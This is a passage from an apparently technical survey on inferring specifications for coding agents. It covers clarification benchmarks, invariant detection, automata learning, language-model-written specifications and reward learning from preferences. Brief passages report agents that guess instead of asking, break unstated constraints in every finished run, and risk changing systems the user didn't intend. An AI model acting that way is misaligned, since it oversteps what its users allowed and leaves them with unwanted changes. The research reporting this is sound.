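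An agent can also look for missing details itself before asking the user, by reading the existing code, running it and reproducing an error. This makes it harder to decide what is worth asking, because some details are easy to find and others are known only to the user.

### Do coding agents notice that something is missing?

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to summarise each of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, conveying the general problem but leaving out the details needed to fix it. Agents then received either the full report or the summary, with permission to ask questions. The instructions ranged from neutral, saying the agent could ask if something was unclear, to strongly encouraging, saying its success depended on having all the details.

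| Model | Did not ask about a summary (neutral) | Asked about a full report (neutral) | Did not ask about a summary (strong) | Asked about a full report (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

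Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at distinguishing summaries from full reports without asking more unnecessary questions. Llama asked about nearly everything once the instructions encouraged questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, and Deepseek-v2 asked fewer when the researchers encouraged them more. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that discovered missing information later got no credit for asking about it.

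These gaps should have been easy to notice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that vague reports written by real users contained more code, error messages and file names than the summaries did. An agent that cannot recognize that information is missing from a summary with almost no detail may do even worse with a detailed report that lacks one important fact.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the others left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or unstated. Context here means things like which input file to use, and constraints are rules about which data and actions are off limits. The researchers also varied the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and decides what text it receives. The table compares the complete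 version with those where the information was missing altogether:

| Missing information | Finished the task | Finished it and kept to the constraints | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

Without the constraints, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. This is a harsh way to score them, since nobody had told them the rule, but it shows why missing constraints are hard to detect. A missing constraint doesn't interrupt an agent's work, so the agent has no reason to ask about it, as it would if it got stuck, which might happen when the goal is missing.

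Agents asked for clarification in only about 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions when they used three of the four harnesses, and in 27% when they used the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, so a user who wants an agent to ask more may not need a different model.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, also found that missing details in instructions for managing servers and deployments mainly led Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode to guess instead of fail. In this kind of work, a wrong guess can lead an agent to change a system the user didn't mean to change.

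### How much do the answers help?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required agents to ask questions about the summaries, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o had the full report, the developers' discussion and the names of the files that needed changes, and it replied that it did not have the information if asked about anything else. All six models solved significantly more problems than they did from the summary alone, and one solved 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own success rate on full reports, and Llama reached 54% of its own.

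The content of the questions mattered more than the number. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they gained about the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Llama asked fewer than three questions on average, and some were vague, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where a fault was, then searched for the file even after getting the answer.

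In *LHAW*, agents could call on a simulated user that had the original instructions and answered only questions about the deleted details. These are the results for two models on tasks that require several software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | One detail deleted | With questions | Two details deleted | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
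| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

Both models solved every task when given complete instructions, because Pu and colleagues had selected tasks the models could solve. Both did better with two details missing than with one when they could ask questions. A larger gap in the instructions may be easier to notice, although the two columns use different shortened tasks.

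Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file". Agents often confidently assumed the wrong meaning, whereas deleting the detail completely sometimes prompted them to ask. Huang and colleagues' results for goals fit this explanation. Nobody answered the agents' questions in *AM-Bench*, and agents succeeded in 25.0% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. The researchers estimated the effect of answers by giving each run that included a question the average result for the complete instructions. This raised the success rate to 31.6% for ambiguous goals and 36.6% for missing ones. For missing constraints, the estimate rose only from 0 to 3.2%, because so few agents had asked.

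These simulated users know exactly what they want and explain it when asked. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the user less helpful in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*. Their 341 tasks involve building a whole game, website or small application. The opening request averages 13 tokens, or about ten words, while the hidden document describing the intended software averages 193 requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol played three kinds of user, modelled on real conversations between developers and coding agents: an expert who answers precisely, a vague user who leaves out details, and one who changes the requirements along the way.

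The model under test asked questions for up to 20 rounds and then wrote its own requirements document. Each hidden requirement counted as +1 if the document covered it, 0 if the document omitted it and −1 if the document contradicted it. The score is the average of these values.

| Model | Useful questions: expert | Vague | Changes mind | Document score: expert | Vague | Changes mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
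| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.3% | 15.3% | 21.6% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 25.5% | 22.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

A question counted as useful if the exchange clarified at least one requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest share of useful questions but wrote the best documents. With the expert, each of its questions clarified 1.4 requirements on average, so it would have needed more than 100 questions to learn everything its documents got right. It usually stopped after two or three rounds, so it probably guessed most of the requirements correctly. The same model also played the user, which may have helped it.

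With the vague user, GPT-5.6 Sol asked questions for 14 or 15 rounds, and more than nine in ten of them clarified nothing. Few real users would put up with that. A real person who types ten words has probably not settled 193 requirements, so they couldn't answer some of the questions yet. Chen and colleagues report that clarification improved both the code and the documents, but a score based on a fixed document can't measure whether the questions helped someone decide what they wanted.

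### Ask, assume or show a draft

An agent that notices a gap in the specification can interrupt the user, continue on an assumption and report it, or build a working draft for the user to correct. According to Pu and colleagues, interrupting breaks the user's concentration and holds up the work until they reply, and too many questions make them trust the agent less. They leave it to future research to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits of interrupting.

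In principle, the agent should ask if

(chance that the assumption is wrong) × (cost of correcting it later) > cost of the question.

If a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong assumption wastes thirty, asking is worthwhile when the assumption has more than a 1 in 15 chance of being wrong. That chance is hard to estimate. Disagreement among samples can help, but as the request for "all users" showed, agreement doesn't necessarily mean the assumption is right. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) trains a classifier to identify requests clear enough to skip the question, but the classifier would have the same problem with the "all users" request.

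Other researchers try to improve which questions the model asks. *CONTRA* (2026) first collects many possible questions, then discards those that are unnecessary or that the instructions already answer. With a limit of five questions, it balanced necessary and unnecessary questions better than three other methods, including two that let the model decide whether to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses the harm caused by wrong assumptions. It measures which kinds of missing information damage the result most, and uses the results to train a model to ask questions.

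Checking a stated assumption takes the user much less effort. If the agent delivers `keep_one` with the note "I kept one copy of each repeated number", the organiser of the prize draw will probably object at once. But the agent can report only the assumptions it has identified, and the note helps only if the user reads it. The note also comes too late if the agent has already emailed the winner or deleted a database.

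A working draft, like a prototype, lets the user object to things that neither side thought to mention. A TiCoder test is a very small draft, since it shows what some of the programs would do with one input. For a full draft, the agent has to do the whole job, and perhaps do it again. In *AM-Bench*, one run with complete instructions used about 107,000 tokens. Asking questions first does not necessarily reduce computation, though. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it asked questions about the summaries and 65 when it did not.

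None of these experiments compares showing the user a draft with asking a question or stating an assumption. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) cites two benchmarks, Asuka-Bench and EvoCode-Bench, that test coding agents over several rounds of revision. Apart from the 15 people in the TiCoder study, the users in these experiments were programs or scripts, or there was no user. *ClarEval* (2026), for instance, writes the possible replies in advance so that every agent faces the same conversation. Such experiments can count questions, steps and tokens, but they can't measure how annoying an interruption is or how carefully a person would check a draft.

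For the prize draw, combining the options seems sensible. The agent can build a draft without asking questions, run it on last year's tickets and a few awkward ones, and list its assumptions next to the result. It should ask before doing anything that is hard to undo, such as announcing the winner.

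## How can general rules be inferred from examples, traces and corrections?

When the organiser of the prize draw reviews a draft and says that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4], the correction specifies only the output for that list. The output for [5,5,6] remains unspecified unless the system also infers the rule behind the correction. A rule stays useful for longer than a corrected output because the organiser can also use it to check next year's version of the program. If the rule is short enough, the organiser can also read it and object to it.

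### Keeping whatever held on every run

Rules can be inferred from the behaviour of an existing program. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes Daikon, a tool that records the values of a program's variables at the start and end of each procedure. Daikon tests 75 kinds of property against these values, such as whether a number stays within a range, a list is sorted or a value belongs to a collection, and reports the properties that no run contradicted.

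Suppose a programmer wants the largest number in a list and writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function returns 0 if every number is negative. (Daikon works on C, C++, Java and Perl, but the method would treat this Python function the same way.) Three runs have these effects on four possible rules:

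| Possible rule | [3,8,5] gives 8 | [−4,2] gives 2 | [−3,−7] gives 0 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is in the list | holds | holds | fails | no |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | holds | holds | holds | yes |
| The result is at least 2 | holds | holds | fails | no |
| The result is never negative | holds | holds | holds | yes |

The third run is a failure, but the data doesn't mark it as one. The method therefore discards the first rule, which the programmer wanted, and keeps the last, which describes the bug. Daikon includes a tool that inserts its rules into the source code. If somebody later fixes the function so that [−3,−7] gives −3, the inserted rule will report the fix as an error.

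More runs would not help, since every list of negative numbers gives 0, though they do help rule out coincidences. Daikon reports a property only if the estimated probability that it holds by chance is below a threshold, so it would need many more than three runs here.

Gaps in the tests cause a different mistake by letting through rules that are too strict for a specification. Without the third run, the rule that the result is at least 2 would also have survived. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. Daikon reported that no item on the stack was ever null, Java's marker for a missing object. The stack can hold null, but the tests never added it. Ernst and colleagues still consider this rule worth reporting because it reveals a gap in the tests.

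A verifier can remove rules of this kind by trying to prove each one for all inputs. In experiments with a Java verifier, it could prove over 95% of the properties that Daikon reported. But a verifier could also prove that `largest` never returns a negative number, because that is true of the code. Proof removes rules that hold only for the test suite, but it keeps rules that correctly describe buggy code. To catch the bug, somebody has to read the rule and think of an input like [−3,−7].

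### Learning which sequences break a rule

Daikon learns from program runs, which can't show that some other behaviour is forbidden. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, from 1987, also uses queries about behaviour that has never occurred. It learns finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as events arrive and accept or reject the sequence so far.

Suppose the program for the prize draw saves valid tickets to a file, and the organiser finds that the last few are missing because the program went on writing after it had closed the file. The rule behind this failure is "no write after close". The file has two states, open and closed, and the automaton needs a third for sequences that have already broken the rule. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, summarise a version of L\* that would learn the rule like this:

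1. The learner asks membership questions about doing nothing, a single write and a single close. All three are fine, so it has no reason to assume more than one state, and it proposes an automaton that accepts everything.
2. The teacher answers this equivalence question with the counterexample "close, write".
3. In the proposal, closing the file leads to the same state as doing nothing. If that were right, a write would be equally acceptable after either. But a write on its own is fine and "close, write" is not, so the learner adds a column to its table for what happens if a write comes next.
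4. "Close" now has a different row from "nothing", which makes it a second state. The learner extends it by one event and finds that "close, write" has a new row too. That is the third state, and extending it produces no further rows.

The finished observation table looks like this:

| Events so far | If the sequence stops here | If a write comes next | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | fine | fine | open |
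| write | fine | fine | open |
| close | fine | wrong | closed |
| close, close | fine | wrong | closed |
| close, write | wrong | wrong | broken |
| close, write, write | wrong | wrong | broken |
| close, write, close | wrong | wrong | broken |

Two sequences belong to the same state if they give the same result for every continuation in the table. The table is closed when extending any known state by one event gives a row that already belongs to a state. Angluin's algorithm also requires the table to be consistent. According to the lecture notes *Learning a DFA*, this means that two sequences with the same row must still have matching rows after the same event is added to both. The version above avoids inconsistency by keeping only one sequence for each state.

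The learner can now read off the automaton. It needed ten membership questions and two equivalence questions, the second of which the teacher answered with "yes". Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, and L\* never creates an unnecessary state, so learning a rule with *n* states takes at most *n* − 1 counterexamples.

The learner can also handle long counterexamples with few questions. If the organiser supplies a log of 1,000 events that ends in a failure, the learner can replace the first half with a short sequence that leads to the same state in its current model, and ask whether the verdict changes. The answer shows which half contains the learner's mistake. Repeating this step finds the useful continuation in about ten questions.

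The membership questions are a bigger burden for a human teacher. Few people would want to decide whether a program may close a file, write to it and close it again, let alone answer ten such questions about one simple rule. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by giving the learner other evidence, or by having something other than a person answer the questions.

### A sentence and one demonstration

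Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, start from a sentence. Their tool, LtlTalk, learns rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events. In this notation, "no write after close" is

G(close → G ¬write),

where G means "always", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

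LtlTalk controls a simulated robot on a grid with wet and dry tiles and coloured items. Suppose a user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and the tool does not recognise the command. The user then steers the robot to that tile and picks up a red item. LtlTalk generates several rules that fit the demonstration, with a preference for those that resemble the sentence:

- pick up one red item there
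- pick up one item of any colour there
- pick up every red item there
- cross a wet tile, then pick up every red item there

It then generates situations in which these rules disagree. It shows the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which eliminates the second rule. Next it shows the robot staying on dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The user accepts this, and only the first rule remains.

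LtlTalk never requires the user to demonstrate a failure. Gavran and colleagues write that people find it simple to demonstrate a task done properly but get confused when asked to show how not to do it. The tool creates its own bad runs by assuming that every part of the user's demonstration is necessary, so if the robot stops one step early or leaves out an action, the task is treated as incomplete.

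Gavran and colleagues ran LtlTalk five times on each of ten tasks they had written. It found the intended rule in 38 of the 50 runs and asked 2.4 questions on average. Without questions, its first guess was right in 15 runs. It found the rule in only 9 runs when it ignored the wording of the sentence, and in only 16 when it did not assume that users stop as soon as the task is done. Users who carry on for a few steps after finishing would presumably cause similar trouble.

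Ten of the 12 failures came from two tasks whose rules were longer than the tool's limit. Raising the limit fixed one of them. The other task was to collect an item from each of two places in any order. The demonstration had to visit one place first, and LtlTalk included that order in the rule. Daikon made the same mistake with the stack, where it treated an accidental feature of the examples as a requirement. A second demonstration was enough to correct LtlTalk's rule.

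### When the teacher cannot answer

L\* requires a definite answer to every question, but a teacher may not have one. For example, the organiser may have no view on whether the program should be allowed to close the file twice.

Stan and colleagues use a program as the teacher and let it answer "don't know" when some acceptable rules allow a sequence and others forbid it. The teacher can also give a conditional fact, such as "if closing the file twice is fine, then so is closing it three times."

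Such facts come up naturally in verification. One of their examples is a track of even length with a token at each end. The tokens always move together in opposite directions, and the task is to prove that they never collide, whatever the length of the track. A rule proves this if it holds at the start, excludes collisions and still holds after every move. One such rule is that the number of places between the tokens is even, and there may be others. For many positions of the tokens, the teacher can't determine whether the rule must include them. But it can determine that if the rule includes a position, it must also include the one that follows after a move.

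The learner leaves unknown answers blank in its observation table. A constraint solver then looks for values for the blanks that agree with the conditional facts and produce an automaton. According to Stan and colleagues, some earlier methods handled an uncertain answer by keeping several unfinished tables, or by splitting into one learner that assumed "yes" and another that assumed "no".

This works for the tokens because any rule that proves they never collide is good enough. It also works if the organiser doesn't care whether the program closes the file twice. It doesn't work if the organiser hasn't thought about it yet, because the solver will fill the blank with whatever is convenient and the organiser may later disagree. A tool for people would need to distinguish "either is fine" from "I haven't decided", and list the blanks it filled in the second case.

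### A language model answers the questions

A language model can answer membership questions that a person would tire of answering. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 for this in the video game Minecraft. Given an instruction such as "sleep at night", the model judges whether a sequence of events is consistent with it. The learner builds an automaton from the answers, and counterexamples come from running the automaton in the game or from a person.

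The model makes mistakes, and ordinary L\* would respond to a wrong answer by adding a state that the rule does not have. CEDAR's learner instead treats two sequences as leading to the same state unless the model's answers about their continuations differ more often than errors would explain. For example, if each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, two sequences with the same correct answer will get different answers 18% of the time. A counterexample overrides any answer from the model that it contradicts.

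CEDAR learns one automaton for a skill, such as mining diamonds, and another for the constraint. It then combines them so that the agent follows only sequences that both accept. The skill automaton had 7 states and the constraint automaton had 9, which allows 63 combinations, but only 17 could occur. The learned constraint applies for the whole run, and the system can combine it with other skills later.

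The person supplied eight counterexamples for "sleep at night", five for mining minerals only at night and four for staying in a particular forest. The forest rule has only two states, so a teacher who made no mistakes would have needed to supply at most one counterexample. Some of the four probably corrected the model's wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents in which a language model writes code to control the player. The instruction was to make a diamond pickaxe and keep collecting diamonds, but to sleep at night. Each agent had five trials, and the researchers also tested versions of Voyager and CodeAct with a handwritten check for sleep:

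| Method | Found a diamond | Kept to the constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Voyager with a check | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CodeAct with a check | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| CEDAR | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

With five trials, CEDAR's true success rate could be from 48% to 100%, and each baseline's could be as high as 52%. If two methods were equally good, one would succeed in all five trials and the other in none in only about 1 of 126 comparisons, so the difference is probably real in this setting. But the comparison covers only one task in one game, and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

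The comparison also depends on when the checks ran. The code-writing agents checked whether to sleep only when a piece of code finished, so a long mining routine could continue into the night. A check that could interrupt the routine might have narrowed the gap without a learned automaton.

It is not entirely clear how much human help CEDAR had. Chen and colleagues write that human counterexamples played no part in the comparisons with code-writing agents. However, the sleep rule they learned from eight human counterexamples has nine states, as does the sleep rule in the combined controller. If these are the same automaton, CEDAR benefited from eight corrections that the other agents did not receive.

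One of the paper's authors gave all the human feedback, knowing what the constraint should mean and how the learner would use each counterexample. An ordinary user might need more attempts or give inconsistent answers. The person and the model might also share a wrong interpretation of the instruction, and the feedback would then not reveal the error. The automaton can refer only to events that the game records, as discussed in a later section.

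### Specifications written by language models

A language model can also write the rule itself instead of answering questions about it, as GPT-4 did when it wrote postconditions for "remove duplicates". Lahiri cites a larger test of such postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one bug in eight, including some that Daikon missed.

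For this purpose, a postcondition has to fail on the faulty code and hold on the repaired version. A language model can sometimes write such a postcondition when Daikon cannot, as with the buggy `largest` function. Given the description "return the largest number in the list", the model may well write that the result must be in the list. The output 0 for [−3,−7] violates that condition. Daikon infers conditions from the runs, so the same output leads it to discard this one. The model's advantage comes from the description, so it disappears if the description does not mention the requirement.

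One in eight also means that about seven in eight bugs got past the postconditions. They can supplement other tests but can't replace them.

Other tools write rules for a whole module. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, which generates conditions that must always hold for a C++ data structure. Daikon found a condition of this kind when it inferred that the top of a stack never lies beyond the end of its array. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen condition can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, leaving people much less to review.

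### Testing a specification

Tests can check a specification before any program exists. If a specification rejects the correct output of a test, it is too strict. To find out whether it is too weak, we can alter the correct output and see whether the specification still accepts it.

Take the contract for finding the elements that two arrays share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong" even though an empty list always satisfies it. Suppose one test says that [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3]. The table shows what the original contract and the corrected one do with this output and with five altered ones:

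| Output | Original contract | Corrected contract |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3], the right answer | accepts | accepts |
| [2,3,4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2,3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects |
| [3,2] | accepts | accepts |

Neither contract is too strict on this test. The original rejects two of the five altered outputs (40%), and the corrected one rejects four (80%). Rejecting all five isn't necessarily better, because [3,2] is also a good answer if order does not matter. Lahiri recommends reporting the share of altered outputs that a specification rejects, partly because a task may have several right answers.

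The score depends on which alterations we choose. If we had only replaced numbers with ones that occur in neither array, as in [2,9], the original contract would have rejected every altered output and scored 100%. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes programmers and language models make. Omitting a shared element is an easy mistake, and it is the one this contract fails to exclude.

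Contracts in a language such as Dafny can contain conditions on infinitely many values, which a computer can't check by running them. Lahiri and his co-workers evaluate these conditions symbolically instead. Across their whole evaluation, the automatic measures found five specifications with errors that the human reviewers had missed. Three had the wrong label, and two had inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

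These measures can also guide repairs. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which writes specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A language model first breaks the description into separate requirements. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list is not empty, that no other element occurs more often than the one returned, and that a rule settles ties. VeriSpecGen then generates three kinds of test: correct outputs that the specification should accept, wrong outputs that it should reject, and invalid inputs that its precondition should exclude. It records which requirement each test belongs to.

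In the example, the first specification accepted 2 as the answer for [1,2], although the rule for ties excludes it. The record linked this failure to the third requirement, so the model could repair only that clause. Once a specification passes all the tests, the model tries to write new tests that the specification will fail.

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on the specification task of the VERINA benchmark. It improved on simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Ye and colleagues check specifications against tests with a procedure taken from VERINA, so the benchmark measures success on the kind of test that the system uses for its repairs.

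VeriSpecGen gets the expected outputs for its tests by running a reference program, which either comes from the benchmark or is written by a language model. Ye and colleagues stress that they use only the program's outputs and take the requirements from the description. This avoids copying the program's internal logic, but a wrong output still produces a wrong test. If `largest` were the reference program, a test on [−3,−7] would require the specification to accept 0. A correct specification would fail that test, and the system might "repair" it until it allowed the bug.

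### Can only the user validate a specification?

Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user." Tests and reference programs are only substitutes for the user. A contract for `keep_one` and another for `drop_repeated` could each score perfectly on its own tests, and no measure would show which one the organiser needs.

This argument is convincing about who has to decide, but it doesn't show that users are the best at finding mistakes. Expert reviewers overlooked the empty list, and software found it. A program can also detect that a specification contradicts itself without knowing anything about the user. People may work out an example incorrectly or change their criteria as they see more outputs.

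The person who asks for the software may not have the final say on every requirement. The organiser of a prize draw can decide whether to void a double entry, but can't waive the law that governs the draw. For a network packet parser, the published standard matters more than the preferences of the programmer who requested it. In such cases, someone other than the user has to confirm part of the specification.

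It therefore makes sense to have software search for doubtful cases and let people judge them. Most organisers couldn't review a contract in logical symbols, but they could say at once whether an empty list is an acceptable answer when both arrays contain 2 and 3. Their answer validates only that part of the contract, so the choice of cases matters. Lahiri similarly argues that a tool should get as many correct specifications as possible from each question it asks the user.

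Even then, approval may not be permanent. The organiser might accept "no write after close" and later want the program to add the winner's name to the closed file. *A Non-monotonic Theory of Oracle-guided Inductive Synthesis*, by Alrajeh, Jha and Seshia, describes two ways to respond to an example that conflicts with a learned specification. The learner can discard the specification and infer a new one from all the examples, but developers may then have to abandon work that relied on the old one. Or it can keep the old specification and add to it. Adding to it would not be enough to allow the winner's name, because the old rule forbids the write. The learner would also have to withdraw the part of that rule that no longer holds.

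## How can a reward function be inferred from corrections and comparisons?

A rule such as "no write after close" either holds or fails. Other requirements are worth giving up for a large enough benefit, and a score can express this better than a rule. Suppose the prize draw now handles a million tickets, and the organiser has hired a developer because `drop_repeated` has become too slow. With Patch A, the function runs faster but returns a set instead of a list, which breaks its interface, the form of input and output that other programs rely on. Patch B only corrects a comment, so it changes neither the speed nor the interface.

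The rule "never break an interface" rejects patch A even if it saves a day of computing. The rule "make it as fast as possible" accepts patch A even if it saves a millisecond and ten other programs stop working. The developer probably wants something in between, which a reward function can express by giving each requirement a weight:

score = *w*<sub>speed</sub> × (speed gain) + *w*<sub>break</sub> × (interfaces broken).

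With weights of (1, −3), one broken interface cancels out a gain of three units of speed. A score is a poor fit for a requirement that nothing should outweigh, such as the law that governs the draw, because a large enough speed gain would make up for a violation. Few developers could say that their weight for interfaces is −3, but most could say which of two patches they prefer.

### Learning weights from choices

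The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns scores into the probability of a choice. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two patches, then

P(B over A) = *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*r*(A) − *r*(B)</sup>).

Patches with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and the better patch becomes a safer bet as the gap grows. Count patch A as one unit of speed and one broken interface. Suppose the system considers two hypotheses about the developer's weights and initially finds them equally likely:

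| Weights (speed, break) | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing B | Belief after one choice of B | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| (1, −3) | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The 0.77 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27). In the halving method, a single answer removed every candidate that contradicted it. Here such a candidate only becomes less likely, because under this model people sometimes make choices that their weights don't favour. The 0.91 assumes two independent choices, such as choices between different patches with the same properties. Asking about the same pair twice mostly tests whether the developer remembers the first answer.

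More choices of this kind would not determine both weights. Patch A also scores −2 under the weights (0, −2), so someone who doesn't care about speed would choose B just as often. A different comparison could separate these hypotheses, such as B against a patch C that is faster and keeps the interface. The probability of choosing C is 0.73 under the weights (1, −3) and 0.5 under (0, −2).

Doubling both weights to (2, −6) doesn't change which patch scores higher, but it raises the predicted chance of choosing B over A to 0.98. Under this model, larger weights could therefore mean either that a developer cares more or that they choose more consistently.

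### One demonstration fits many reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does. Suppose the developer can install A or B and installs B. Even if we assume that the developer always takes the best option, every pair of weights that adds up to zero or less fits this choice. The weights (1, −3) fit, as do (−1, 0), which describe someone who dislikes fast programs. The weights (0, 0) also fit, because every option is equally good to someone who is indifferent to everything.

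Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour in any single task. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent faces the same task, because it can copy what the person did. It can cause errors in a new case, as when an agent using the weights (−1, 0) wrongly rejects patch C for being fast.

### Corrections and rejections as choices

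People usually reject a patch, edit it, or stop the program rather than compare two finished patches side by side. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes interpreting all such behaviour, including pushing a robot away or switching it off, as choices, often implicit, that provide information about the reward. The Bradley-Terry model extends to more than two options by making the probability of choosing each one proportional to *e* raised to its score.

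To use this, the system has to know what the person could have done instead. If the developer rejects patch A, the alternative is to leave the code unchanged, which scores 0, like patch B. One rejection therefore also raises the belief in (1, −3) from 0.5 to 0.77.

If the developer edits patch A until it returns a list again, the result is patch C. A and C differ only in the broken interface, so the correction shows which part of A was wrong, which a rejection would not. But editing takes effort, which the system should subtract from the score of the edit. Suppose the edit takes one unit of effort. With weights of (1, −3), leaving A alone scores −2 and editing it scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the model predicts an edit with probability 0.88. If the edit takes four units, this probability falls to 0.27. A developer who leaves patch A alone may therefore just be busy, and a system that treats silence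 as approval will underestimate how much they care about interfaces.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses several kinds of feedback to teach a robot about side effects. The robot already has a reward for its task, such as reaching a goal, and learns a separate penalty for damage, such as breaking a vase on the way. The robot interprets feedback more rigidly than the choice model does. When a person corrects an action, the robot assumes that every action except the correction is unacceptable in that situation. When a person picks the safer of two actions, the robot marks the other as unacceptable, even though the person picks at random if both are safe.

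Their robot also chooses which kind of feedback to request. It bases this choice on how likely the person is to respond in each format, how much effort a response takes and how well the format has worked so far, and it adds a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated settings and assumed that all feedback is immediate and accurate.

### A stated reward is also evidence

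Sometimes the developer does write a reward function, but it leaves something out. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence of what the developer wants, valid mainly in the situations the developer considered. It assumes that the developer chose a reward function that would lead to good behaviour in those situations.

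Suppose the developer writes "reward speed", or (1, 0), while thinking only of private scripts that no other program uses. No patch to such a script can break an interface, so the weights (1, 0) and (1, −3) select the same patches. A developer whose true weights are (1, −3) could just as well write (1, 0), so the written reward leaves the two hypotheses equally likely.

The same words are stronger evidence of the developer's real weights if the developer had patches A and B in mind. Writing (1, 0) would then select patch A, which scores −2 for a developer whose real weights are (1, −3). If developers choose between the two possible rewards by the Bradley-Terry formula, that developer writes (1, 0) with probability 0.12, while one whose real weights are (1, 0) writes it with probability 0.73. If the system initially considered both sets of real weights equally likely, it should now be 86%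 sure that interfaces don't matter.

A system that moves from private scripts to a shared library should therefore ask about interfaces or prefer patch C, which scores 1 under both hypotheses. The method needs a description of the situations the author had in mind, which a short request to a coding agent rarely includes.

### Demonstrating only after a surprise

Amin and colleagues study an agent that works for the same person on one task after another. Each task has its own known reward, *R*, such as points for parking a car. The person also has preferences, θ, that apply to every task but are unknown to the agent. For example, the person may not want the car to box in its neighbours, which it can do even when it parks successfully. The agent should maximise θ + *R*. For the developer, *R* might reward fixing a particular bug, while θ covers speed and interfaces throughout the project.

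In each task, the agent proposes what to do. The person says nothing if the proposal is worse than the best option by no more than a tolerated loss, ε. If it is worse than that, the agent has surprised the person, who then demonstrates what they would have done. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises, even if the tasks arrive in the least helpful order. Amin and colleagues' algorithm works like this:

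1. The agent starts with all weights between −1 and 1 and encloses them in the smallest possible ellipsoid. With two weights, this is a circle around a square.
2. It takes the centre of the ellipsoid as its guess, and proposes the option that scores best under this guess plus the task's own reward.
3. If the person is not surprised, the ellipsoid stays the same.
4. If the person demonstrates another option, the agent cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre. It keeps the weights that favour the demonstrated option over its own at least as much as the guess did.
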